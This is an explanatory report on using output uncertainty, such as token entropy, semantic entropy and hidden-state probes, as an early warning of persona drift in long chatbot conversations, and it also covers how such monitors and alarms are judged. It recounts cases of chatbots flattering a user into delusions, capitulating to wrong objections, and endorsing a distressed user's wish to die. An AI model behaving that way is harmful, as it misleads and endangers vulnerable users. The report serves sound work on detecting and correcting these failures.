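# Output uncertainty as an early warning of persona drift in long conversations

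## What is the early-warning idea, and what would count as a warning?

Persona drift is the gradual movement of a language model's behaviour away from its persona, the character it presents to the user, during a conversation. A chat assistant that starts out careful and matter-of-fact may, hundreds of messages later, flatter the user, endorse false beliefs or comply with requests it would have refused at the start. The early-warning idea is that such changes might appear in the model's output uncertainty (how spread out its possible outputs are at a given point) before they appear in its replies. If so, the model's operator could track uncertainty turn by turn and step in before the harm occurs. Almost no published study tests this directly against persona drift. Most of the relevant evidence concerns related failures, in which models lose track of a task, give in to a user who objects, or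 answer requests they should refuse.

### A conversation that changed by degrees

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. The conversation lasted about 300 hours over 21 days, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million words. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reconstructs the conversation. It moved from pi to number theory and physics, and when Brooks remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called the observation "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considered this the turning point, when the tone changed from accurate to flattering. Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and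 ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". It later told him that his mathematics had broken standard encryption and that he should warn the authorities. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

The change had no obvious single moment, which makes the case hard for an operator. OpenAI would have wanted to know on the first night, before Brooks had acted on any of it, that this conversation among millions was going wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran classifiers (models that label text) over the transcript. According to Futurism, they marked more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement". Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes Adler's view that OpenAI had classifiers able to catch this but had not connected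 their output to the rest of its safety process. OpenAI replied that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress.

Classifiers of this kind read replies the model has already written. The transcript cannot show whether ChatGPT's uncertainty changed before its tone did, because it records the words but not the probabilities the model assigned to them.

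### Why companies want a warning

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example is a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

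OpenAI has more recently reported over 95 percent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further training to recognise risk that emerges over time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the underlying rates, so these figures do not show how often responses are still unsafe.

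In an account of how its Claude models handle users in distress, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that carried a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, and in 86 percent of multi-turn scenarios on the same subject. The two tests used different material, so length alone may not explain the difference. Multi-turn results also don't get worse with every release. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports multi-turn results about level with the previous model's and somewhat worse results on single harmful requests.

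An operator would want the warning early because drift may be hard to correct once it has started. In a further test, Anthropic took older conversations in which a Claude model may have been sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) and had newer models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10 percent of cases. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction, but the company compares the task to steering a ship that is already moving.

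### How a model produces a reply, and what entropy measures

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each turn, the chat software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages and the user's new message into one text. From that text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token. A reply of 300 tokens therefore involves 300 probability distributions, each of which depends on all the text before it.

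A conversation can change how a model behaves even though its parameters stay fixed, because the model's own earlier replies are part of its input and a continuation that fits them becomes more probable. Toner calls chatbots "improv machines" for this reason. Brooks's case roughly demonstrates the effect. When he finally described his discoveries in a fresh chat with Google's Gemini, it put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". But DT Next reports that when reporters placed Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 in the middle of the original conversation, with fewer than 20 earlier messages as context, both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had.

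Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is close to zero after "The capital of France is", where nearly all the probability falls on "Paris", and higher after "My favourite colour is", where many tokens share the probability. *ERGO* (2025), a method for resetting conversations that have become confused, averages this token-level entropy over a reply to get one value per turn, and takes the difference from the turn before. The sequence of such values over a conversation is its uncertainty trajectory. Semantic entropy is a related measure of how far several sampled replies differ in meaning, so two wordings of the same answer do not count as disagreement.

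Neither quantity measures truth. A model can put 99 percent of its probability on a false statement, and ChatGPT's assurances to Brooks could have come from sharply peaked distributions or fairly flat ones. Entropy also changes for many harmless reasons. For example, a poem can continue in more ways than the answer to a sum. A monitor has to distinguish these harmless changes from the ones that precede drift.

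### Different breakdowns, possibly different precursors

The persona that drifts can be either the default assistant character that developers train into a model or a role that a prompt assigns. For example, models played students with ADHD in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026).

Definitions of drift differ on whether the change must be gradual. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a tendency to move gradually away from the personality the provider specified, and Leins and colleagues also describe a progressive decline. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as a change, at any speed, in the model's observable way of responding compared with matched reference contexts. The difference matters for early warning because, in the long coding sessions *ContextEcho* studied, the change was often already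 present at the first measurement. If the shift is complete by then, a monitor sampling at the same points cannot observe a gradual phase.

Persona collapse here means the point at which the persona is no longer recognisable in the model's replies. Two 2026 papers use the term differently, and neither concerns a change during a conversation. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues apply it to populations of simulated people who all come out alike. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* applies it to damage from fine-tuning (further training) on insecure code.

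A persona can collapse without a long drift beforehand. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an always-on agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that abruptly began to refer to Paul as someone else. The cause was a software fault, not the repeated automated status checks that he first suspected of wearing the persona away. The system supplied Paul's description when a session started but left it out on every later turn. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, compared with none of the 20 in which the description stayed in place. One automated check was enough to trigger the failure, so a monitor that waited for a slow build-up would have missed it. In a variant where the user did not address the agent by name, none of ten replies showed the confusion openly, so a person reading the transcript would have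 missed it, but all ten agents identified themselves as Claude when he asked who was speaking.

Capitulation is narrower, and happens when a model drops its answer after the user objects without offering new evidence. For example, a model correctly gives 7 × 8 as 56, the user writes "I think it's 54", and the model apologises and agrees. The model's persona may still be intact, since an eager-to-please assistant can capitulate in character. Capitulation takes a single exchange, so any warning sign would have to appear in the model's uncertainty about its first answer or in earlier rounds of pushback.

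A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) distinguish three routes to the harmful behaviour they observed: a single jailbreak prompt, slow escalation by the user, and drift caused by the conversation's content without deliberate escalation. A single prompt can succeed on the opening turn, leaving no earlier turn that could provide a warning. The other two routes develop over several turns, so a warning could appear before the harmful response. In one of their conversations, Llama 3.3 70B first described its goal as providing assistance, later told a simulated user in distress that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

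Evidence about one of these events therefore does not necessarily apply to another. Even if entropy predicts capitulation on arithmetic questions, it may be useless as a warning that a companion chatbot is slowly becoming a user's only confidant.

### Association, detection and prediction

Suppose researchers collect many 20-turn conversations, and in some of them the model departs from its persona at turn 15. They could then make three easily confused claims about uncertainty.

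The weakest form of the early-warning idea is association, meaning that uncertainty differs between the conversations that went wrong and those that did not. This could be true even if uncertainty never changed within any conversation. Lu and colleagues found that models drifted far more in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding ones. If philosophical prose also has higher entropy than code, entropy and drift will be correlated just because both depend on the topic. Another problem with averaging over a whole conversation is that the average includes the turns after the breakdown.

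Detection is the claim that uncertainty is abnormal at turn 15 itself. This is useful because a system that checks each reply before displaying it can withhold a bad one. OpenAI already blocks some replies this way with classifiers. But the 14 earlier turns remain in the model's input, and the user has already read them.

Output uncertainty is an early warning only if it changes while the replies still fit the persona, say at turn 12, and does so more often in conversations where the persona later breaks down than in conversations where it doesn't. To test this, researchers must use only data up to turn 12, set the alarm threshold before they look at outcomes, and compare conversations at the same stage. They do not need to show that uncertainty causes the breakdown, only that it improves on predictions made from the topic and number of turns alone.

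Existing studies of harmful conversations show how much these claims differ, though none measures output uncertainty. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found sycophancy in more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages. Because every participant had come to harm, we can't tell from this figure whether the rate is different in harmless conversations. The researchers ask companies to share borderline cases too, partly to find early warning signs. Adler's classifiers, which were run on the Brooks transcript, are an example of detection after the fact.

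An experiment by Lu and colleagues comes closer to prediction. They took readings of a model's internal activity along the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They produced 2,750 opening turns by giving models different roles, took a reading on each, and followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The further the first reading lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully on the second turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The signal preceded the harm, but it accounts for only about 15 to 27 percent of the variation, and the researchers created the differences by assigning roles instead of waiting for models to drift. The reading also requires access to the network's internals, whereas entropy needs only the output probabilities.

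### How to judge an alarm

Lead time is the number of turns between an alarm and the breakdown it predicts. If the alarm comes at turn 12 and the breakdown at turn 15, the lead time is three turns. The lead time needed depends on how the alarm is handled. Software can insert a reminder of the persona within one turn, while a human reviewer may need many turns.

A false alarm is an alarm that is not followed by a breakdown. For example, entropy may jump because the user has asked for a poem, while the assistant stays in character to the end. The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of conversations in which the breakdown occurs. If 2 conversations in 1,000 break down, the base rate is 0.2 percent, and most alarms may be false even with a fairly accurate monitor. OpenAI contrasts hundreds of millions of safe interactions with "much rarer" cases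 that call for caution, and says part of its goal is to avoid overreacting in ordinary conversations.

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, which here is the probability that it rates a random conversation that broke down as riskier than a random one that did not. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 ranks such pairs correctly 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it cannot show how many alarms would be false. It also does not measure lead time, so a detector that reacts only at the moment of breakdown can score very well.

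A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 100 answers with 70 percent confidence each, it gets 70 of them right. Changes in an overconfident model's uncertainty may still warn of drift, but poor calibration makes it hard to use the same warning threshold for different models.

An uncertainty alarm would also have to work better than a reminder every few turns, which is simple and needs no access to probabilities. Leins and colleagues ran 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns and compared corrections at fixed intervals with corrections triggered when a monitor detected drift. They found no evidence that the triggered timing worked better. The content of the correction mattered more. Repeating the full persona description reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent, while an instruction written for the particular behaviour that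 had slipped reduced it by 87 percent. Their monitor relied on other models' ratings of finished replies, so it could detect drift only after it happened, and an earlier signal might do better.

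## How is a model's uncertainty measured at each turn?

An uncertainty monitor has to give each turn of a conversation a numerical score. The scores that take the least compute use the probabilities the model already calculates as it writes. Others, such as semantic entropy, take more because they require sampling several replies to the same message. Researchers developed most of these measures to find wrong answers to single questions, so good results on trivia questions do not show that the measures can track a persona over many turns.

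### Entropy and likelihood of tokens

At each position in a reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability p. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the probability, 1 if two tokens are equally likely, and 3 if eight are. Many papers use natural logarithms, which give a result in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a reply of n tokens, the average token-level entropy is

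H̄ = (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ) / n,

which is the value *ERGO* computes for each turn.

Likelihood is a simpler measure that uses only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of these, so it shrinks exponentially with length, and any long reply looks improbable. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms:

L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n.

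Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that long replies are no more uncertain than short ones. In their tests, it made a large difference on questions whose answers varied in length but none on questions with very short answers.

Likelihood can also miss uncertainty that entropy captures. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. If a single alternative has the remaining 0.5, the entropy at that position is 1 bit. If the remaining 0.5 is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the entropy is about 6 bits, but the likelihood is the same.

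### What these values mix together

Token-level entropy can be high even when the content of a model's answer is certain, because it also measures uncertainty about phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that might produce either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", where entropy is high at the first word. Style and topic also affect entropy, as when a user asks for a poem.

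Averaging can also hide a large change at a single token, because uncertainty is very uneven within a reply. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) plots the entropy at each token of a typical reply by Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The entropy is near zero at most positions and spikes at a few, which the paper calls commitment steps. In a reply of 300 tokens, a rise from 0 to 1 bit at one position increases the average by only 0.003 bits. The position where a model starts to write either "As your tutor" or "As an AI model" could matter a great deal for its persona but hardly affect the average. A monitor could track the highest values in each reply, but many of those will come from harmless choices, such as how to open a sentence.

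Sampling settings such as temperature also affect entropy. Temperature flattens or sharpens the distribution before the software draws a token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At temperature 2, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. An operator who changes the temperature partway through a conversation would therefore see a jump in entropy that has nothing to do with the conversation.

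### Grouping replies by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to separate doubt about content from doubt about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method, which has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same input, usually ten, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the replies that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes these comparisons, taking the question into account, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer.
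3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the totals, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the probability of group c.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with three sampled answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", grouping them by meaning changes nothing, and the entropy is 1.36 bits. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two merge into a group with probability 0.9, and semantic entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

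Farquhar and colleagues also describe a discrete version, which needs no token probabilities. It replaces P(c) with the share of samples in each group. For example, suppose an operator has assigned a model the role of a maths tutor and samples ten replies to "Who are you?" If all ten describe the tutor, the semantic entropy is 0 bits. If seven describe the tutor and three a general assistant, it is

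−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits.

If ten samples split five, three and two among three characters, the entropy is 1.49 bits. The maximum is 3.32 bits, when each sample gives a different character. When a question has fixed options, such as yes or no, the software can sort the samples by option and skip the entailment check. Applying the same formula to the counts for each option gives decision-space entropy.

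### How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an early family of open models, at sizes up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and CoQA, where it answers from a passage, and sampled ten answers per question. For the largest model, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The model gave an average of 3.89 distinct answers to the trivia questions it got wrong and 1.89 to those it got right. Counting distinct answers alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so much of the signal there comes from whether the samples disagree at all.

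The 2024 study tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, using sentence-length answers. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full version.

Both studies test whether uncertainty detects a wrong answer to a single question. Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with the random seed. Their method does not catch errors that a model makes consistently. In an example from *Semantic Energy* (2025), five samples all contain the same wrong answer, so semantic entropy is 0. To catch such confident errors, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026)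 combines entropy with a classifier trained on labelled right and wrong answers. It tests this only on short questions and on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Semantic entropy can also miss persona drift when a model gives the same wrong answer consistently. When Fraile Navarro's faulty agent, Paul, was asked who was speaking, all ten replies identified the speaker as Claude. Semantic entropy on that question would have been 0, the same as if all ten had answered "Paul". A monitor should therefore record which answer the samples agree on as well as how much they agree.

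The software can separate answers that agree or group answers that differ. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which it separated answers that gave a full launch date from one that gave only the year, and so reported uncertainty where there was little. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group behind both studies, describes a case in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent answers to a question about which of the two encephalitis inflames.

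Semantic entropy also treats any two meanings as either the same or different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as strongly as from "house". Their alternative measures how similar two meanings are, and it performed better across 60 combinations of models and question sets. Graded similarity could be useful for personas, since a tutor becoming slightly warmer is a much smaller change than a tutor claiming to be the student's only friend, but their experiments, too, used factual questions.

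### What ten samples can miss

If a model has a 5 percent chance of abandoning its persona when answering a question, all ten samples would stay in character in about 60 percent of ten-sample checks (0.95¹⁰). An operator would need 59 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one departure.

The error also makes a trajectory noisy. The true entropy in this example is 0.29 bits, but ten samples cannot produce that value. They give 0 if no sample departs from the persona, 0.47 if one does, and 0.72 if two do. Even if the model's probabilities don't change between one turn and the next, the two estimates will differ more than half the time. The estimates are also too low on average, at about 0.21 bits.

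*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias for five models with up to 12 billion parameters. It treated semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value and compared it with the discrete version from ten samples. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average, mainly because the samples miss rare meanings.

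To estimate the total number of meanings, including those that never appear in the samples, McCabe and colleagues adapt a method ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. If n samples contain k distinct meanings, of which f appear only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total is kn/(n − f). For example, if ten samples split six, two, one and one among four meanings, two meanings appear once, so the estimate is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5. Combining this estimate with a measure of how similar the replies are reduced the average squared error for every model and question set tested. For Mistral 7B on one set, the error fell from 1.37 to 0.68.

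The Good–Turing formula does not help when all ten samples agree. No meaning appears only once, so the formula estimates that only one meaning exists, and the entropy stays at 0. This case matters most for an early warning, because the operator is looking for a small chance of departure from the persona in a model that still seems stable.

A Bayesian estimate handles unanimity better because it assumes from the start that other meanings are possible. If there are two possible meanings and every split between them is equally plausible beforehand, ten unanimous samples give an expected entropy of 0.36 bits. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) builds on this approach by also using the probabilities of the sampled replies. If a reply has a probability of 0.9, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.9, so even one sample is informative. The method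 keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, and harder questions therefore get more samples. It matched the error detection of the original method with 59 percent as many samples.

The result depends partly on the prior, the starting assumptions that Ciosek and colleagues set using a small sample of questions. An operator would have to set the prior again for conversations. If the model's true chance of departure is 0.1 percent, a prior that assigns a high probability to disagreement will overstate the risk.

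### Reading uncertainty from inside the network

Generating ten samples per turn also takes time and money. OATML estimates that the total computation, including the comparisons between replies, is roughly ten times that of a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate a five- to tenfold increase and describe a way to avoid nearly all of it.

A semantic entropy probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether semantic entropy would be high or low from the model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes internally at each token). To train one, Kossen and colleagues recorded a hidden state for each question and used ten sampled answers to label the question as high or low entropy. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require the correct answers, and the trained probe needs only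 the hidden state from a single run of the model.

Across several open models, the probes distinguished high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They did almost as well using the hidden state from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. In a conversation, an operator could therefore act on the user's message before the model replies.

Kossen and colleagues also checked that the probe responds to changes in the model's uncertainty. They had Llama 2 7B answer trivia questions from memory, then gave it passages containing the answers. Its accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had been trained without passages.

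Probes were still worse than sampling at detecting wrong answers, and some of their success may come from recognising the type of question. On one biomedical set, probes for Llama 2 7B scored very highly even when they read the network's early layers. Kossen and colleagues suspect this is because many of the set's questions are yes-or-no, and these tend to have low semantic entropy. In a long conversation, a probe could similarly track the topic instead of uncertainty. The longest answers in these experiments averaged about 100 characters, so an operator would have to train and test new probes on real conversations before relying on them.

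### From single values to a trajectory

A monitor can build an uncertainty trajectory by applying these measures to the live reply at every turn, or by asking the same test question at every turn and measuring the answers.

When uncertainty is measured on live replies, the prompt changes at each turn. If semantic entropy is 0.5 bits after a question about algebra and 1.5 bits after a request for career advice, the rise could come from the conversation so far or from the new prompt. Long replies add another difficulty because the model can present the same facts in a different order. When Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to biographies written by GPT-4, one regenerated version of a sentence might describe the person's family and another their profession. The samples differed in meaning only because of this freedom in ordering. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted individual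 claims from each biography, wrote questions that those claims would answer, and sampled new answers to the questions.

To apply the same idea to a conversation, the software asks the model a fixed test question after each turn. It copies the conversation so far, adds the question to the copy, samples ten answers, and deletes the copy. The user never sees the question, and it doesn't affect later replies. Since the question and the sampling settings are the same each time, any change in the answers beyond sampling noise must come from the preceding conversation.

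For the tutor, the operator might ask "In one sentence, what is your role here?" The answer should stay the same throughout, so disagreement is easy to interpret. A control question unrelated to the persona, such as a sum, would also help. If uncertainty rises on both questions, the model may have trouble with long conversations in general.

This approach can miss drift if the question doesn't test the part of the persona that is changing. A tutor could still describe its role perfectly while flattering the student in every live reply. The question may also act as a reminder of the role, making the copy behave better than the model does in the real conversation. A monitor could record token-level entropy from the live replies alongside the test answers with almost no extra computation, but it should keep the two series separate.

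Once each turn has a value u, the monitor needs rules to decide what counts as unusual. The table illustrates four common features with a made-up trajectory of 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 bits.

| Feature | Calculation | Value at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Current value minus the average of the first three turns | 0.45 bits |
| Change | Current value minus the previous one | 0.20 bits |
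| Trend | Kendall's rank correlation between turn number and value | 0.87 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean of all six values | 0.03 bits² |

Subtracting the entropy of the opening turns from the level accounts for some models and topics having higher entropy from the start. The change responds quickly, but sampling noise affects it more than the other features because both values used to calculate it contain errors.

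Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of turns. It takes the number of pairs in which the later value is higher, subtracts the number in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. Here 14 of the 15 pairs rise and one falls, which gives 13/15. The score ranges from −1 when the values always fall to 1 when they always rise, and a single extreme value has little effect on it. But it ignores the size of changes, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 to 0.22 scores as highly as one from 0.2 to 1 to 3. Short windows can also be misleading, because four unrelated values will appear in rising order by chance once in 24 times, which is often enough to cause false alarms in a long conversation.

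Variance increases when the uncertainty values become unstable, even if they show no upward or downward trend. A steady rise also increases variance, so an operator interested in instability should remove the trend first.

### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every token probability and hidden state, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can do the same for their own models. Outside developers, who use those companies' models through an API (an interface for sending requests from software), can see much less.

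Anthropic offers a compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's API. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this layer ignores requests for token probabilities and returns only one reply per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Developers using it can still compute discrete semantic entropy but not token-level entropy.

Access to token probabilities from OpenAI's models varies by model and setting. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of each chosen token. The code in the thread has reasoning switched off. Requests for two or more alternatives at each position often failed, although one user later got 20 from GPT-5.4. Length-normalised likelihood requires only the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but entropy also requires those of the alternatives.

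The thread also quotes an error message stating that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, developers can switch reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction in the error message still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never provide token probabilities. The evidence on Google's models is older. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for token probabilities, which is weak evidence about Gemini 4.

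Even when an API returns alternative tokens, it may limit them to the 20 most likely. *ERGO* notes that this makes entropy estimates less reliable, especially for short replies. If the top 20 tokens hold 90 percent of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 others, treating that remainder as a single token underestimates the entropy by about 1 bit. The error falls to 0.01 bits if the top 20 hold 99.9 percent. The underestimate is therefore largest when the model is most uncertain, which could shrink the rise in entropy that a monitor is meant to detect.

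Hidden reasoning causes a different problem, because a reasoning model may settle the main question in a long working text before its visible reply begins. Suppose the reasoning leads the model to stay in character in 70 percent of runs and to drop the persona in the other 30 percent. Within any one run, the visible reply follows from the reasoning, so its token-level entropy may be close to zero. Sampling ten complete runs would reveal the split, with an expected entropy near 0.88 bits. For reasoning models behind an API, repeated sampling is therefore more informative than token-level entropy and more widely available.

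## What happens to a model's persona over a long conversation?

Studies since 2024 have found persona drift in most of the models they tested, but their results differ on how fast it happens, how large it is and where it leads. None of the main studies recorded output uncertainty, but they show what kind of change an early-warning monitor would have to predict.

### Losing an assigned role

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one playing the user. Each copy had its own system prompt. To check whether the copy playing the chatbot was still following its prompt, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the user's message with a test question and generated a new answer, leaving the original conversation unchanged. For example, a model with the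 prompt "Always reply in French" had to answer "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and a short program estimated how much of the answer was in French.

Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more stable, but its score for following its own prompt still fell by 10 percent. Llama 2 also drifted when the simulated user had no persona, so the partner's prompt cannot fully explain the drift. Many of the 100 prompts set a rule about form, such as answering in exactly ten words, and a model that breaks such a rule may not have changed in character.

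Li and colleagues suggested that the drift comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each attention head in the network gives the earlier tokens weights that sum to 1. In one head of Llama 2 7B, the total weight on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one round to the next, a pattern the researchers call attention decay. The growing length of the text doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because it would also make the weight fall during a reply. The researchers propose a geometric explanation based on a simplified model of the network, in which the chatbot's tokens stay in the same narrow region of its internal space as the system prompt, while a user's messages can bring in tokens from outside and widen the region.

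Attention decay and drift occur together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Li and colleagues also tried to reduce drift by increasing attention to the system prompt. If the prompt's share of attention is π, their method replaces it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Llama 2 70B then followed its prompt more closely, but its score on a general knowledge test fell. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because extra attention could strengthen a prompt's effect even if something other than attention decay had weakened it. Repeating the prompt also helped, and worked better in the later rounds.

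A chatbot that plays the user reacts to the model under test, so each can make the other drift. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Persistent Personas?* by fixing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each conversation lasted 102 rounds. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and opinions. In the other half, the user sent general questions and requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers then cut each conversation at ten points, from before the first message to the end, and added the same test questions after each cut.

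The personas faded in both kinds of conversation, and more so when the user made ordinary requests. A judge model (a language model that grades replies) rated how well each reply fitted the character's background and style, and whether it avoided references to being an AI. All three ratings fell. In a personality test, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and toward the answers the same models gave when they had no role. Larger models kept more of the persona, but even the largest lost some of it. All the conversations fitted within the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in), so the persona description was still part of their input.

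The models' wording also shifted toward that of the ordinary assistant rather than becoming erratic. Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for combinations of words that distinguished replies in character from replies without a role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played Gaston, the hunter in Beauty and the Beast, it tended to use "Gaston" together with "fights". Without a role, it tended to use "As an AI". By the final round, the researchers found 41 percent fewer distinguishing combinations than at the start.

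Models in a role initially followed general instructions less well than models without one, but in the interviews this gap closed as the role faded. When the user made ordinary requests, quality rose at first and then fell, even for models that had no role, so fading personas cannot account for the whole decline. These ratings are the least reliable in the study. When one of the researchers rated 50 replies, agreement with the judge model was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's κ = 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a separate test, a program checked whether replies met precise constraints. Accuracy on this test fell steadily in the conversations with ordinary requests and fluctuated without a clear trend in the interviews.

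At the start, models playing a role were more likely than the default assistant to answer harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. As the conversation went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and came closer to the default. Playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but it refused after 102 rounds of interview. The interviews also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Playing the witch Mary Sibley, the same model first gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show and later declined. A safety team might welcome a return to default behaviour, but an operator who has set up a Socratic tutor could regard the same change as a breakdown. The researcher and the judge model agreed almost perfectly on refusals (κ = 0.96).

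### Leaving the default assistant

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to track drift in models with no assigned role. To find the axis, they had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which made 1,200 replies. A judge model discarded replies that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the hidden states, also called activations, over the remaining replies to get a vector for each role, and did the same for replies in the default character. The axis is the difference between two averages:

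v = (mean activation as the assistant) − (mean activation across the roles).

The further a reply's activations extend in the direction of v, the more assistant-like the reply is. The researchers also found that the direction along which the roles differed most from one another was similar to v. In all three models, bards and ghosts lay toward one end of this direction, while consultants and reviewers lay toward the other, near the assistant.

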